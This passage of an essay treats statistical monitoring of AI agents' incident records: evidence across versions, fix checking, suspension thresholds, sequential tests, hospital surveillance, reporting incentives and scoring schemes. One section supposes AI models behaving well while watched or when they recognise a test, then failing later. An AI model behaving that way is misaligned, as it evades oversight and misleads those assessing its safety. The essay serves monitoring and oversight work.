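When a developer replaces a model, the strictest response is to start the record again. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, explain that the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider this too strict because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant.

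A simple compromise is to carry over part of the old version's record. If the old version completed four million tasks with two incidents and the assessor gives this evidence a weight of 25%, the new version starts with a record of half an incident in one million tasks. The weight should apply to the incidents as well as to the tasks without incidents. Glickman chose such weights for chess by testing which ones gave the best predictions, and gave one set of less relevant games about half weight.

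*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from the developer's usual claim that the new system is at least as good as the old one. Its main example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The assessor knows the old system well and states how confident they are that the new one is no more likely to fail. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

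Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than 0.1% of demands. The table gives the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system after a number of tests without failure.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | 0.129% | 0.103% |
| 90% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

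The assessor's confidence in the new system heavily affects the result after ten tests but hardly affects it after 1,000. A developer who wants to deploy quickly therefore has to justify the claim that the new system is better, though extensive testing makes that claim mostly unnecessary.

No amount of testing brings the figure below 0.1%, because the assessor has not ruled out that both systems fail at exactly that rate. The assessor can remove this limit by defending a stronger belief about the old system. If the assessor is 50% confident that the old system has no faults and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, 10,000 clean tests reduce the figure to about 0.004%. That much confidence in the old system may be reasonable for simple shutdown software, but it is hard to defend for an AI agent that can respond differently to the same request.

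Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's estimated failure rates as the prior for a new version is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is better. In one of their examples, this prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 per 100,000 after 100,000 clean tests, but the worst case is 2.6. Clean tests quickly rule out very high failure rates. If the improvement has turned very high rates into moderately high ones, the tests take longer to rule those out. If the assessor is only 90% confident in the improvement, the worst case is about 11 per 100,000.

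The same mathematics applies when a system's users or surroundings change but the system does not. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that conditions in the new rocket would be no more demanding, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch.

Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The developer is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver in each city, and 95% confident that it is at least as safe in the second city as in the first. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver in the second city. By their formula, a car with no record in the first city must drive about 81 million miles in the second without a death. If it has already driven 460 million miles in the first city without a death, it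 needs only about 17 million in the second. But if it has driven 10 billion miles in the first city without a death, the requirement rises to about 112 million.

More good evidence from the first city should not make the car look worse in the second, but it does here because the stated beliefs leave open the strange possibility that the car is nearly perfect in the first city and just below standard in the second. Salako and colleagues agree that readers should reject this possibility. The assessor can exclude it by adding a belief supported by experience, such as the belief that systems that do very well in one setting usually do well in similar ones.

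### Checking a fix

After an incident, the developer usually changes the system and says the problem is fixed. The assessor then has to judge whether the failure can still happen and whether the fix has caused new failures.

A short test of the repair is convincing only if the old system failed it often. If an agent took a harmful action in 80% of runs of a scenario before the fix, and the fix did nothing, the chance of ten clean runs afterwards would be about one in ten million. If the agent failed in only one run in 1,000, ten clean runs would be almost certain whether or not the fix worked, and the developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out an unchanged rate with 95% confidence. So it is worth finding conditions that reliably reproduce the failure before trying to repair it. The tests should also include variations on the original scenario, because a developer can easily fix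 one form of a failure and leave the others.

New faults are harder to rule out, since they could appear anywhere. Littlewood and colleagues note that bug fixes are more likely to improve a system than to make it worse, and suggest 50% as a cautious figure for confidence that the repaired system is no worse. Salako and colleagues would base the figure on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. For AI models, that history should include less obvious harm, such as when a model trained to refuse dangerous requests starts refusing harmless ones too.

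The kind of fix affects how much of the old record still applies. If the developer adds an independent check that blocks deletions, the agent should fail only in situations where it would have failed before, so nearly all of the record still applies. The check itself has a small risk of causing problems. If the developer retrains the model, its behaviour may change on tasks unrelated to the incident, and the assessor should treat it as a new version.

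A developer may ask the assessor to remove an incident from the record once the fix has passed its tests. In the earlier example with a pseudo-count of 1, an incident after four million clean tasks doubled the estimated rate from 0.20 to 0.40 per million tasks. If there is an 80% chance that the fix removed the cause, the assessor could count the incident as 0.2 incidents instead of removing it, which gives an estimate of 0.24 per million.

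This is reasonable for one incident but not as a general policy. A system that had ten incidents with ten different causes, each successfully fixed, would end up with an almost clean record, although its history strongly suggests that an eleventh cause remains. Each incident is also evidence against the tests that missed the fault before release, and Salako and colleagues warn that a reassessment that ignores this may be too optimistic. The assessor should therefore keep a separate count of incidents with new causes, and a fix should never reduce that count.

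## When to suspend a system and when to restore it

An estimate of an agent's incident rate doesn't settle whether its owner should switch it off. The decision also depends on how much harm an incident would do and what the owner would lose without the agent. Looking one week ahead, the owner should suspend the agent if

chance of an incident × harm per incident > cost of a week's suspension

The cost of suspension includes lost work and any harm done by whatever replaces the agent.

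In the earlier example, safe agents have an incident in 2% of weeks and unsafe ones in 20%. Suppose an incident costs $100,000 and a week's suspension costs $8,000. The owner should suspend the agent once its weekly chance of an incident exceeds 8%, which happens when the probability that it is unsafe is above one in three. An owner who puts that probability at 10% expects $3,800 of harm a week and keeps the agent running. One incident raises the probability to 53% and the expected weekly harm to about $11,500, so the owner suspends the agent. The auditor who began at 1% reaches only 9% after the same incident and would leave the agent running.

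Sometimes the costs alone determine whether to use an agent, before any incident happens. If an incident would cost a hospital $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.8% a week, and the hospital shouldn't use even a safe agent. For a games studio that would lose only $20,000, the threshold is 40%, so it has no reason to suspend even an unsafe one.

Suspension also stops the owner from gathering evidence, because an agent that is switched off adds neither incidents nor weeks without incidents to its record. The owner needs other grounds for restoring it, such as tests of a fix or a trial in which the agent proposes actions and a person approves them.

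### Why restoration needs a stricter threshold

Suppose the owner uses the same threshold, a one-in-three probability that the agent is unsafe, for both suspending and restoring it. After the incident, the agent goes into a supervised trial that is as informative as normal use. Four weeks without another incident lower the probability from 53% to 33%, and the owner restores the agent. Another incident soon afterwards would raise the probability to about 83%, and the owner would have to suspend the agent again.

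At the threshold, running the agent costs as much as suspending it, so restoring it then would not recover the cost of the switch. If retesting and reconnecting the agent costs $20,000, the owner should wait until running it saves enough to repay that. When the probability has fallen to 10%, running the agent saves $4,200 a week, which covers the cost in about five weeks. The owner would then wait 12 quiet weeks before restoring the agent, instead of four.

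Economists call this kind of gap hysteresis. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) analysed a firm that can enter or leave a market where the price moves at random. The firm should enter only when the price is well above its running costs, and leave only when the price is well below them. The gap was significant even when switching costs were small, and *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that it tends to widen as those costs grow.

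When suspending and restarting a system is expensive or disruptive, its owner also has reason to wait longer before suspending it. This is a drawback for safety, because the owner tolerates more risk in the meantime. Keeping a tested replacement ready reduces the expense and disruption, which makes it reasonable to suspend earlier.

Bank regulators already use separate thresholds for suspending and restoring a model. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a trading desk may use its bank's own risk model to calculate how much capital it needs, provided the model tracks the desk's results. The desk loses this right if the correlation between the two falls below 0.70. To regain it, the desk must have a correlation above 0.80, score well on a second measure, and stay within a limit on unexpectedly large losses for 12 months.

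The Basel Committee also uses penalties short of suspension. A bank's overall model predicts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Up to four larger losses in 250 days bring no penalty. Five raise the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten or more raise it to 2.00, and the bank may lose permission to use its model. An accurate model would produce five or more such losses in about 11% of 250-day periods, but ten or more in only about one period in 4,000. The penalty therefore increases with the strength of the evidence against the model. In exceptional cases, when a market crisis makes accurate models fail at several banks, the regulator can let those banks keep using their models. AI regulators would need a similar exception for shared faults like the one in Irregular's test environment.

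To prevent constant switching, Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, suggest a different approach, which is to act only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period or number of observations. Waiting suits a car's camera, which produces a stream of readings, but it would be reckless for an agent that has just deleted a customer database.

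### Wald's sequential test

An owner who checks the evidence every week has many chances to be misled by bad luck. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s to control this risk. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford describe how the tester updates a running score after each observation. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for all the evidence so far. The tester accepts one hypothesis if the score passes an upper boundary, accepts the other if it passes a lower boundary, and otherwise keeps collecting data. No test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

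Suppose a regulator regards 0.01 incidents a week as acceptable and 0.05 as unacceptable, and will tolerate a 5% chance of each error. The boundaries are then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for suspending the system and −2.94 for clearing it. If incidents are independent, each one adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 to the score, and each week of exposure subtracts 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04:

score = 1.61 × incidents − 0.04 × weeks

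One incident therefore offsets 40 clean weeks. The table shows when the regulator would reach a decision, starting from a score of zero.

| Incidents | Suspend if they all happen within | Clear after a total of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 74 weeks |
| 1 | never | 114 weeks |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 155 weeks |
| 3 | 47 weeks | 195 weeks |

These boundaries do not depend on the prior or on the harm an incident would do. A score of 2.94 multiplies the odds that the system is unacceptable by 19, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 68%, but a prior of 1% to only 16%. An owner who starts at 10% and wants to suspend the system when the probability reaches one in three needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.5, which puts the upper boundary at 1.5. One incident in the first two weeks would then be enough to suspend the system.

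Wald's test ends once it has cleared a system, but the system may change afterwards. If the regulator simply let the score run on, 200 clean weeks would take it to −8, and it would take seven incidents in quick succession to trigger a suspension. *Debate*, an article about monitoring surgeons, describes a version called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which avoids this:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + latest evidence)

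Because the score never falls below zero, a good run can't hide a later decline. In the example, two incidents within six weeks would lead to suspension even after ten clean years. The drawback is that every system eventually triggers an alarm. A system with the acceptable incident rate would trigger one after about 20 years on average, and a system with the unacceptable rate after about 62 weeks and about three incidents. A regulator who finds 62 weeks too slow must accept more false alarms or find better evidence than a count of incidents.

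### What the tests would have found in hospitals

Hospital records go back far enough to show how such tests perform. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's method retrospectively to deaths among infants who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. It also applied the method to deaths among the older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of the people in his care.

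The tests adjust for risk, much as Elo adjusts for the difficulty of a task, so a death counts for more if the patient was likely to survive. With the scores in *Debate*, a test for doubled odds of death adds 0.68 when a patient with a 1% risk dies and 0.29 when a patient with a 50% risk dies.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. The same test could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared him with. It didn't flag everyone, since a team of heart surgeons in London showed no significant deviation from expected performance. Nobody publishes comparable incident rates for AI agents doing similar work, so the date of an alarm would also depend on which data and comparison a regulator chose.

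The test also came close to official judgements in Massachusetts. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* re-examined 23,020 heart bypass admissions between 2002 and 2007. The test flagged six cases of unusually high annual mortality at three hospitals, while the state's reports had identified five cases at two hospitals.

Choosing a test after the bad results have arrived is much less reliable. In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London stopped heart transplants amid concern that more patients were dying than before. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 of the hospital's transplants, using a death rate of 15% as the benchmark. At the end of the series, three tests indicated too many deaths and four did not. Wald's test, set to distinguish a 15% death rate from a 20% one, had crossed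 its upper boundary at the 56th operation, in 1990.

The chance of a false alarm at some point in the series ranged from 0.2% to 28%, depending on the test. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate this chance if they choose the test after seeing the poor results. AI developers and regulators should therefore write down their test, benchmark and boundaries before deployment. If they wait for an incident, the system's critics and its developer can each find a test that gives the result they want.

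### Should penalties go beyond Bayes' rule?

Leaving an unsafe system running usually does more damage than suspending a safe one. The threshold for suspension already allows for this difference, so the difference doesn't support some assessors' view that trust should fall further after an incident than Bayes' rule implies.

Strategic behaviour provides a better argument. Suppose a flawed agent behaves exactly like a safe one during its first year, when people watch it closely, and then starts having incidents in 20% of weeks. The clean year is no evidence against this kind of flaw, because both kinds of agent were equally likely to produce it. If the owner thought a flaw was 10% likely at the start, the probability is still 10% after the year, and the first incident raises it to 53%. An owner who assumed that flawed agents misbehave from the start would have almost ruled out a flaw by then,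 and one incident would barely change that.

A sharp fall in trust after an incident can follow from Bayes' rule if the assessor considers the hypothesis that earlier good behaviour was strategic. This is a serious possibility for AI models, which may behave better when they recognise a test. Firms can also behave strategically by building a good record and then cutting their spending on safety.

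Penalties can also change a firm's conduct. If skipping a safety review saves $50,000 and raises the chance of an incident by two percentage points, a firm that cares only about money will skip it unless an incident would cost the firm more than $2.5 million. Deterrence is therefore a reason for fines or longer suspensions, but it is not evidence of how likely the system is to fail.

Herd and Heinemann put the penalty into the estimate itself. Their method uses subjective logic, which divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into three parts. After r good observations and s bad ones,

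belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

They applied it to a system that detects traffic cones for cars. In testing, the system had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim that it works well. They then ran it in a driving simulator and checked ten frames of video at a time. A frame counted as a violation if the system missed at least half of the nearby cones. The update is

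new opinion = (not window) ⊠ (old opinion ⊕ window)

where "window" is the opinion based on the latest ten frames. The symbol ⊕ adds the new evidence to the old, and ⊠ then moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the window.

If one of the ten frames is a violation, the window's disbelief is 1/12. Adding the counts alone would leave the overall belief at 0.956. If the second step moves a twelfth of that belief to disbelief, the belief drops to 0.876 and takes about 4,400 frames without a violation to recover. Herd and Heinemann's simulations showed the same immediate drop and slow recovery.

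They say this departs from Bayes' rule in order to respond quickly to danger. It works as an alarm, but the result is no longer a probability that an owner can multiply by the cost of an incident. The penalty is also a share of the whole record, so one violation cancels more past successes when the record is longer. On the same assumption about the size of the transfer, a system with one violation in every 1,000 frames would have a belief of only about 11% after 100,000 frames. Discounting old evidence would limit this problem.

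### Keeping separate records

Cars that share what their sensors detect face a similar problem with strategic behaviour. A hacked car can report dozens of objects truthfully and lie about one, for example by hiding an oncoming vehicle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, designed a trust estimator for this case. It compares each report with what other cars observe and gives it a consistency v between 0 and 1. The report then adds

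good evidence = v × n / (n + 1)

bad evidence = (1 − v) × n² / (n + 1)

For reports that agree well enough with the other cars, n is 1, and the designer can choose a larger number for the rest. If n is 3, a flat contradiction adds 2.25 units of bad evidence, while full agreement adds 0.5 units of good evidence. The estimator gives both amounts more weight when the other cars' evidence is strong. Trust is the good evidence divided by the total, including the prior.

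The estimator also uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test to find objects about which a car persistently disagrees with the others, and keeps a separate score for each object. The car's overall trust can't exceed the lowest of these scores, so truthful reports about other objects can't make up for a repeated lie.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated driving data in which the attacker reported honestly for ten frames and then lied about one object for ten more. They compared it with an existing method that pools all of a car's reports, and with versions of that method whose penalties were two and four times as harsh.

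| Method | Hidden object: attackers caught | Hidden object: honest cars flagged | Invented object: attackers caught | Invented object: honest cars flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records | 90% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Pooled record | 97% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| Pooled, penalty × 2 | 99.8% | 23% | 23% | 19% |
| Pooled, penalty × 4 | 99.8% | 31% | 36% | 32% |

With the harshest penalty, the pooled method flagged 36% of attackers who invented an object and 32% of honest cars, so its flags barely distinguished attackers from honest cars. Increasing the penalty couldn't recover the information lost by pooling. But separate records need time to work. When attackers invented an object for only five frames, Liu and colleagues caught about 1% of them. They also warn that an attacker could escape detection by switching between objects.

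An assessor who keeps a separate record for each kind of work could likewise let the worst record limit an agent's permissions. But with many records, at least one will probably look bad by chance. If each of 20 independent records has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The assessor should either require stronger evidence before any record triggers an alarm or restrict only the kind of work in which the alarm occurred.

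### Escaping a bad record

A penalty has little effect if the developer can escape it by releasing the same system under a new name. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem in online communities, where a person with a bad reputation can open a new account.

In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. When players can't change their names, they can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. When they can, a cheater returns as a newcomer and escapes punishment if newcomers receive full trust.

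Friedman and Resnick show that established players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly at first. A cheat who takes a new name then has to go through the bad treatment again. If a share α of players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff per round is about

1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of players leave each round, the loss is about 5%, and it begins with honest newcomers who have done nothing wrong. In large groups where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better.

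If customers trust a new AI agent more than one that has had an incident, developers have a reason to release the old agent under a new name. Suppose customers assume a 10% chance that any new agent is unsafe, and a 53% chance for an agent that has had an incident. The developer can wait 12 weeks without another incident for the estimate to return to 10%, or rename the agent and return to 10% immediately. To remove this incentive, customers would have to treat every unknown agent as if it had just had an incident, which would be unfair to honest new developers.

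Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid this problem. An entry fee makes new names expensive, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. An identity that each person can obtain only once prevents renaming without excluding anyone, and people can use it without revealing who they are. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a register that links each system to its developer and to the earlier models it was built from. Established developers could then no longer pass as new, though new developers would still have to start with low trust.

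### When penalties discourage reporting

The main objection to harsh penalties is that they give firms a reason to hide incidents. A firm that cares only about money will report an incident if

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty after concealment

If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for concealment must be more than five times the penalty for a reported incident to discourage hiding incidents. Raising only the penalty for reported incidents will reduce the number of reports and make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. People who report on others can also fear being penalized for it. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave deserved negative feedback, apparently because they feared receiving it in return.

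Missing reports distort a firm's record and also undermine the other uses of incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that people use reports to discover new risks, check whether safeguards work and price insurance.

Several researchers have proposed safe harbours, which protect firms from some legal consequences if they report honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from a policy institute, recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends trying out safe harbours for early and candid reports. It would combine them with compulsory reporting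 of near misses, independent investigations of serious incidents and rules about which data developers must keep. Those measures would make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered, which would discourage concealment without a larger fine.

A safe harbour can protect a firm from fines and lawsuits, but the firm still has a reason to stay silent, because an honest report is evidence about the system and customers or regulators may have to restrict the system in response. Assessors can reduce this deterrent by giving credit for what a report shows about the firm's monitoring. They should also treat a concealed incident as a sign of others. Extending the safe harbour to the system's permissions would go too far, because customers would then keep using a system that its own developer had reported as dangerous.

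## The schemes compared on one incident history

Suppose an agent runs for 49 weeks without an incident, has one in week 50, and then runs for 50 more weeks without another. Four assessors estimate its weekly chance of an incident from this record, each using a different scheme.

One assessor uses a gamma prior with a pseudo-count *a* of 0.5 and no pseudo-exposure (b = 0). Another starts from the same prior but multiplies past incidents and past weeks by a forgetting factor of 0.95 each week. A third uses a two-hypothesis prior, with a 90% chance that the agent is sound and has an incident in 0.1% of weeks, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and has one in 5% of weeks. The last applies an Elo-type rule to the natural logarithm of the odds of an incident:

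new log-odds = old log-odds + 0.3 × (outcome − predicted chance)

The outcome is 1 for a week with an incident and 0 for a week without one. Elo requires a starting rating, so this assessor enters week 50 with a forecast of 1.0%, to match the gamma prior.

| Scheme | Before the incident | Just after it | 50 clean weeks later | Immediate rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma prior | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.9-fold |
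| Gamma prior with forgetting | 2.7% | 8.1% | 2.9% | 3.0-fold |
| Two-hypothesis prior | 0.15% | 1.7% | 0.28% | 11-fold |
| Elo-type rule | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.3-fold |

### Why the rises differ

With a gamma prior and a pseudo-count of 0.5, the first incident triples the estimate, as before, and the extra week of exposure lowers the result slightly. Forgetting barely changes this multiple because the half-incident in the prior keeps its full weight. But forgetting also limits the record to less than 20 weeks of exposure, so the estimate is higher throughout than it would be without forgetting.

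Under the two-hypothesis prior, a flawed agent is 50 times as likely as a sound one to have an incident in a given week, so the incident raises the probability of a flaw from 0.9% to 32%. The Elo-type rule adds about 0.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35 regardless of how long the clean record was.

The two-hypothesis estimate rises the most, 11-fold, but it is still below the forgetting scheme's estimate from before the incident. An owner who suspends the agent when its weekly chance of an incident exceeds 8%, as in the earlier example, would suspend it only under the forgetting scheme.

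Fifty clean weeks undo most of the rise under both the forgetting scheme and the two-hypothesis prior, but for different reasons. Under the forgetting scheme, the incident keeps only 8% of its weight after 50 weeks. Under the two-hypothesis prior, the incident keeps its full weight, but a flawed agent would have only an 8% chance of completing 50 clean weeks, so those weeks are strong evidence against a flaw.

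### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest of that scheme as it was.

| Change | Before the incident | Just after it | 50 clean weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma: *a* is 1, not 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Gamma: *b* is 50 weeks, not 0 | 0.51% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Forgetting: factor is 0.99, not 0.95 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Forgetting: factor applies to the prior too | 0.22% | 5.6% | 0.40% |
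| Two hypotheses: 1% chance of a flaw, not 10% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.12% |
| Two hypotheses: sound agents have incidents in 1% of weeks, not 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Elo: step size is 1.13, not 0.3 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |

Applying the forgetting factor to the prior is the most surprising change. It turns a threefold rise into one of about 26-fold, because the prior's half an incident shrinks to 0.04 by week 49. This is an established form of the method. *Sequential Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Count Data* (2016) multiplies both *a* and *b* by the factor each period, so the prior fades along with the data. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) explains that this assumes the true rate drifts at random and is no more likely to rise than to fall. An assessor who thinks AI systems are more likely to get worse unnoticed than to get better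 should not make this assumption.

The two-hypothesis result depends mostly on the incident rate assumed for a sound agent. Raising that rate from 0.1% to 1% of weeks cuts the likelihood ratio from 50 to 5 and the rise from 11-fold to 1.2-fold. Few assessors could confidently say which rate is right for a new agent.

For Elo, the step size matters most, and chess usually uses values even smaller than 0.3. The starting rating also matters. With a step size of 0.3, an assessor who started at even odds would still estimate a 7% weekly chance of an incident after 49 clean weeks.

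### A second incident

The next table adds a second incident, either ten weeks after the first or just after the 50 clean weeks, and gives the estimate immediately after that incident.

| Scheme | Second incident in week 60 | Second incident in week 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma prior | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Gamma prior with forgetting | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Two-hypothesis prior | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Elo-type rule | 1.7% | 1.5% |

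After the second incident, in week 60, the two-hypothesis estimate rises above the plain gamma estimate, and the probability of a flaw reaches 94%. Further incidents can hardly raise the two-hypothesis estimate, because its prior allows no rate above 5%. If the agent were really having incidents in 20% of weeks, the assessor would never find out from this scheme. The Elo-type estimate is still below 2% after two incidents in 11 weeks.

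Only the forgetting scheme and the Elo-type rule give results that depend on when the incidents happened, and the effect is much smaller for the Elo-type rule. At the end of week 101, the forgetting scheme gives 3.5% if the second incident came in week 60 and 7.9% if it came in week 101. The gamma prior gives 2.5% in both cases, and the two-hypothesis prior gives 3.3%.

Staff also have to decide whether the second event is a new incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. If staff record the week-60 event as part of the first incident, the gamma estimate at that point is 2.5% instead of 4.2%. Recording it that way would be a mistake if the developer had claimed to have fixed the fault, because the repeat shows that the fix failed.

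### What comparisons on games have found

Nobody has a large public record of AI incidents on which to compare these schemes, but *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) compared rating systems on eight datasets containing millions of games. Each system predicted the result of each game before using it to update its ratings. The paper scored the predictions by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

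Researchers compared Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill with two more complex systems, Elo2k and Pairwise. Elo2k gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Pairwise keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
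| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.635 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| AI chatbots | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill predicted about equally well. One of the three had the lowest loss on each dataset except Hearthstone, a card game in which the "players" were 27 types of deck. The three did well even though statistical tests on all eight datasets rejected Elo's model of how games are decided.

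To explain this, Tang and colleagues split the loss into two parts. One is the error that remains even with the best possible ratings, because the model is too simple. The other, called regret, is the extra loss from learning the ratings along the way. A complex model can reduce the first part, but it has more numbers to learn, so its regret is larger. With few games per player, regret dominates and simple systems do better. Complex systems began to do better on some datasets once there were more than about 2,000 games per player.

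The comparison has two limits. Tang and colleagues tuned each system on the same games they used to score it, whereas an assessor has to choose settings before seeing the results. Their version of Glicko also didn't widen the rating deviation over time, so the tests provide little evidence about how best to allow for hidden change.

Other comparisons broadly agree that the choice of system matters little when data are scarce. *Skill Issues* (Bober-Irizar, Dua and McGuinness, 2024) compared several systems on professional matches of the video game Counter-Strike. After training on 500 randomly chosen matches, Elo predicted 59.3% of results correctly, Glicko-2 60.1% and TrueSkill 59.1%. Simply comparing the teams' win rates gave 58.8%. The choice of training matches mattered more. Average accuracy was 60.4% when the selection favored close contests between teams with few earlier matches, and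 56.4% when it favored the teams with the most. An assessor with a limited budget may therefore gain more from choosing informative tests than from refining the formula.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap. On three sets of contests between AI models, Elo's accuracy was a median of 3.6 percentage points below that of the other systems, which were about equally accurate. This is possibly because Tang, Zhang and colleagues gave Elo a fixed step size, whereas Tang, Wang and Jin let it shrink as games accumulated, which has part of the same effect as Glicko's deviation.

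### Why the results may not carry over

Most of these games were fairly even, so every result was informative. A week in which an agent has a 1% chance of an incident provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as an even game. The 100-week history therefore provides about as much information as four games, compared with 39 for the average StarCraft player.

The finding that simple schemes do better with little data probably applies to AI incidents, where data are even scarcer. An assessor with two incidents cannot estimate a separate volatility or a dozen interacting causes. The main schemes predict games equally well, but this probably does not carry over to AI incidents. Evidence from dozens of games largely overrides each scheme's starting assumptions, but evidence from one incident does not, which is why the four estimates above range from 1.3% to 8.1%.

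Even sports ratings can take a long time to settle. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, applied Elo to six years of men's international football and found that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged. In an earlier study of ice hockey, Szczecinski and Tihon got a log loss of 0.678 from both a simple fixed-step rule and a version of the Kalman filter, compared with 0.688 from using only the overall frequency of home wins. When results are this noisy, two schemes can score the same because neither has learned much from them.

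An average over games also gives all errors equal weight. A chess federation loses little by overrating a player, but an owner who underestimates an agent's incident rate may leave it running while it harms people.

### Scoring a scheme for AI incidents

A fair test would fix each scheme's settings in advance and score its forecasts on later weeks. Log loss is a suitable score because a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. It also penalizes false reassurance heavily. If an incident happens, a scheme that gave it a 0.1% chance loses 6.9 points, while one that gave it a 5% chance loses 3.0.

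The more familiar Brier score, based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, can favor falsely reassuring forecasts when events are rare. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, an event has a true probability of 10%, and a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that for any event less likely than not, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Log loss gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens.

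One history is far too little to choose a scheme by log loss. From week 50 to week 100 of the example, the Elo-type rule has a total log loss of 5.2, the gamma prior 5.6, the forgetting scheme 5.9 and the two-hypothesis prior 6.9. An assessor who forecast 1% every week and never revised would score better than all four, at 5.1. If a second incident then happened in week 101, the forgetting scheme would have the lowest total, 9.5, compared with 9.7 for both the Elo-type rule and the fixed forecast.

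Serafini and colleagues calculated how much data a reliable comparison needs. In their example, two forecasters each make 10,000 forecasts of a rare event, one always giving 0.1% and the other a third of that. More than 12 events would favor the higher forecast, fewer than two would favor the lower one, and any number in between would be inconclusive. Even if 0.1% were exactly right, there would be only about a 21% chance of more than 12 events. Collecting 10,000 weekly observations would mean following about 200 agents for a year, so regulators would have to pool records from many developers. Regulators should also report the uncertainty in any difference between schemes and be willing to declare a tie.

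The records also need to be reasonably complete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A scheme tested only on the incidents that monitors caught could look accurate even though its forecast incident rate was much too low.

#### Detection delay and false suspensions

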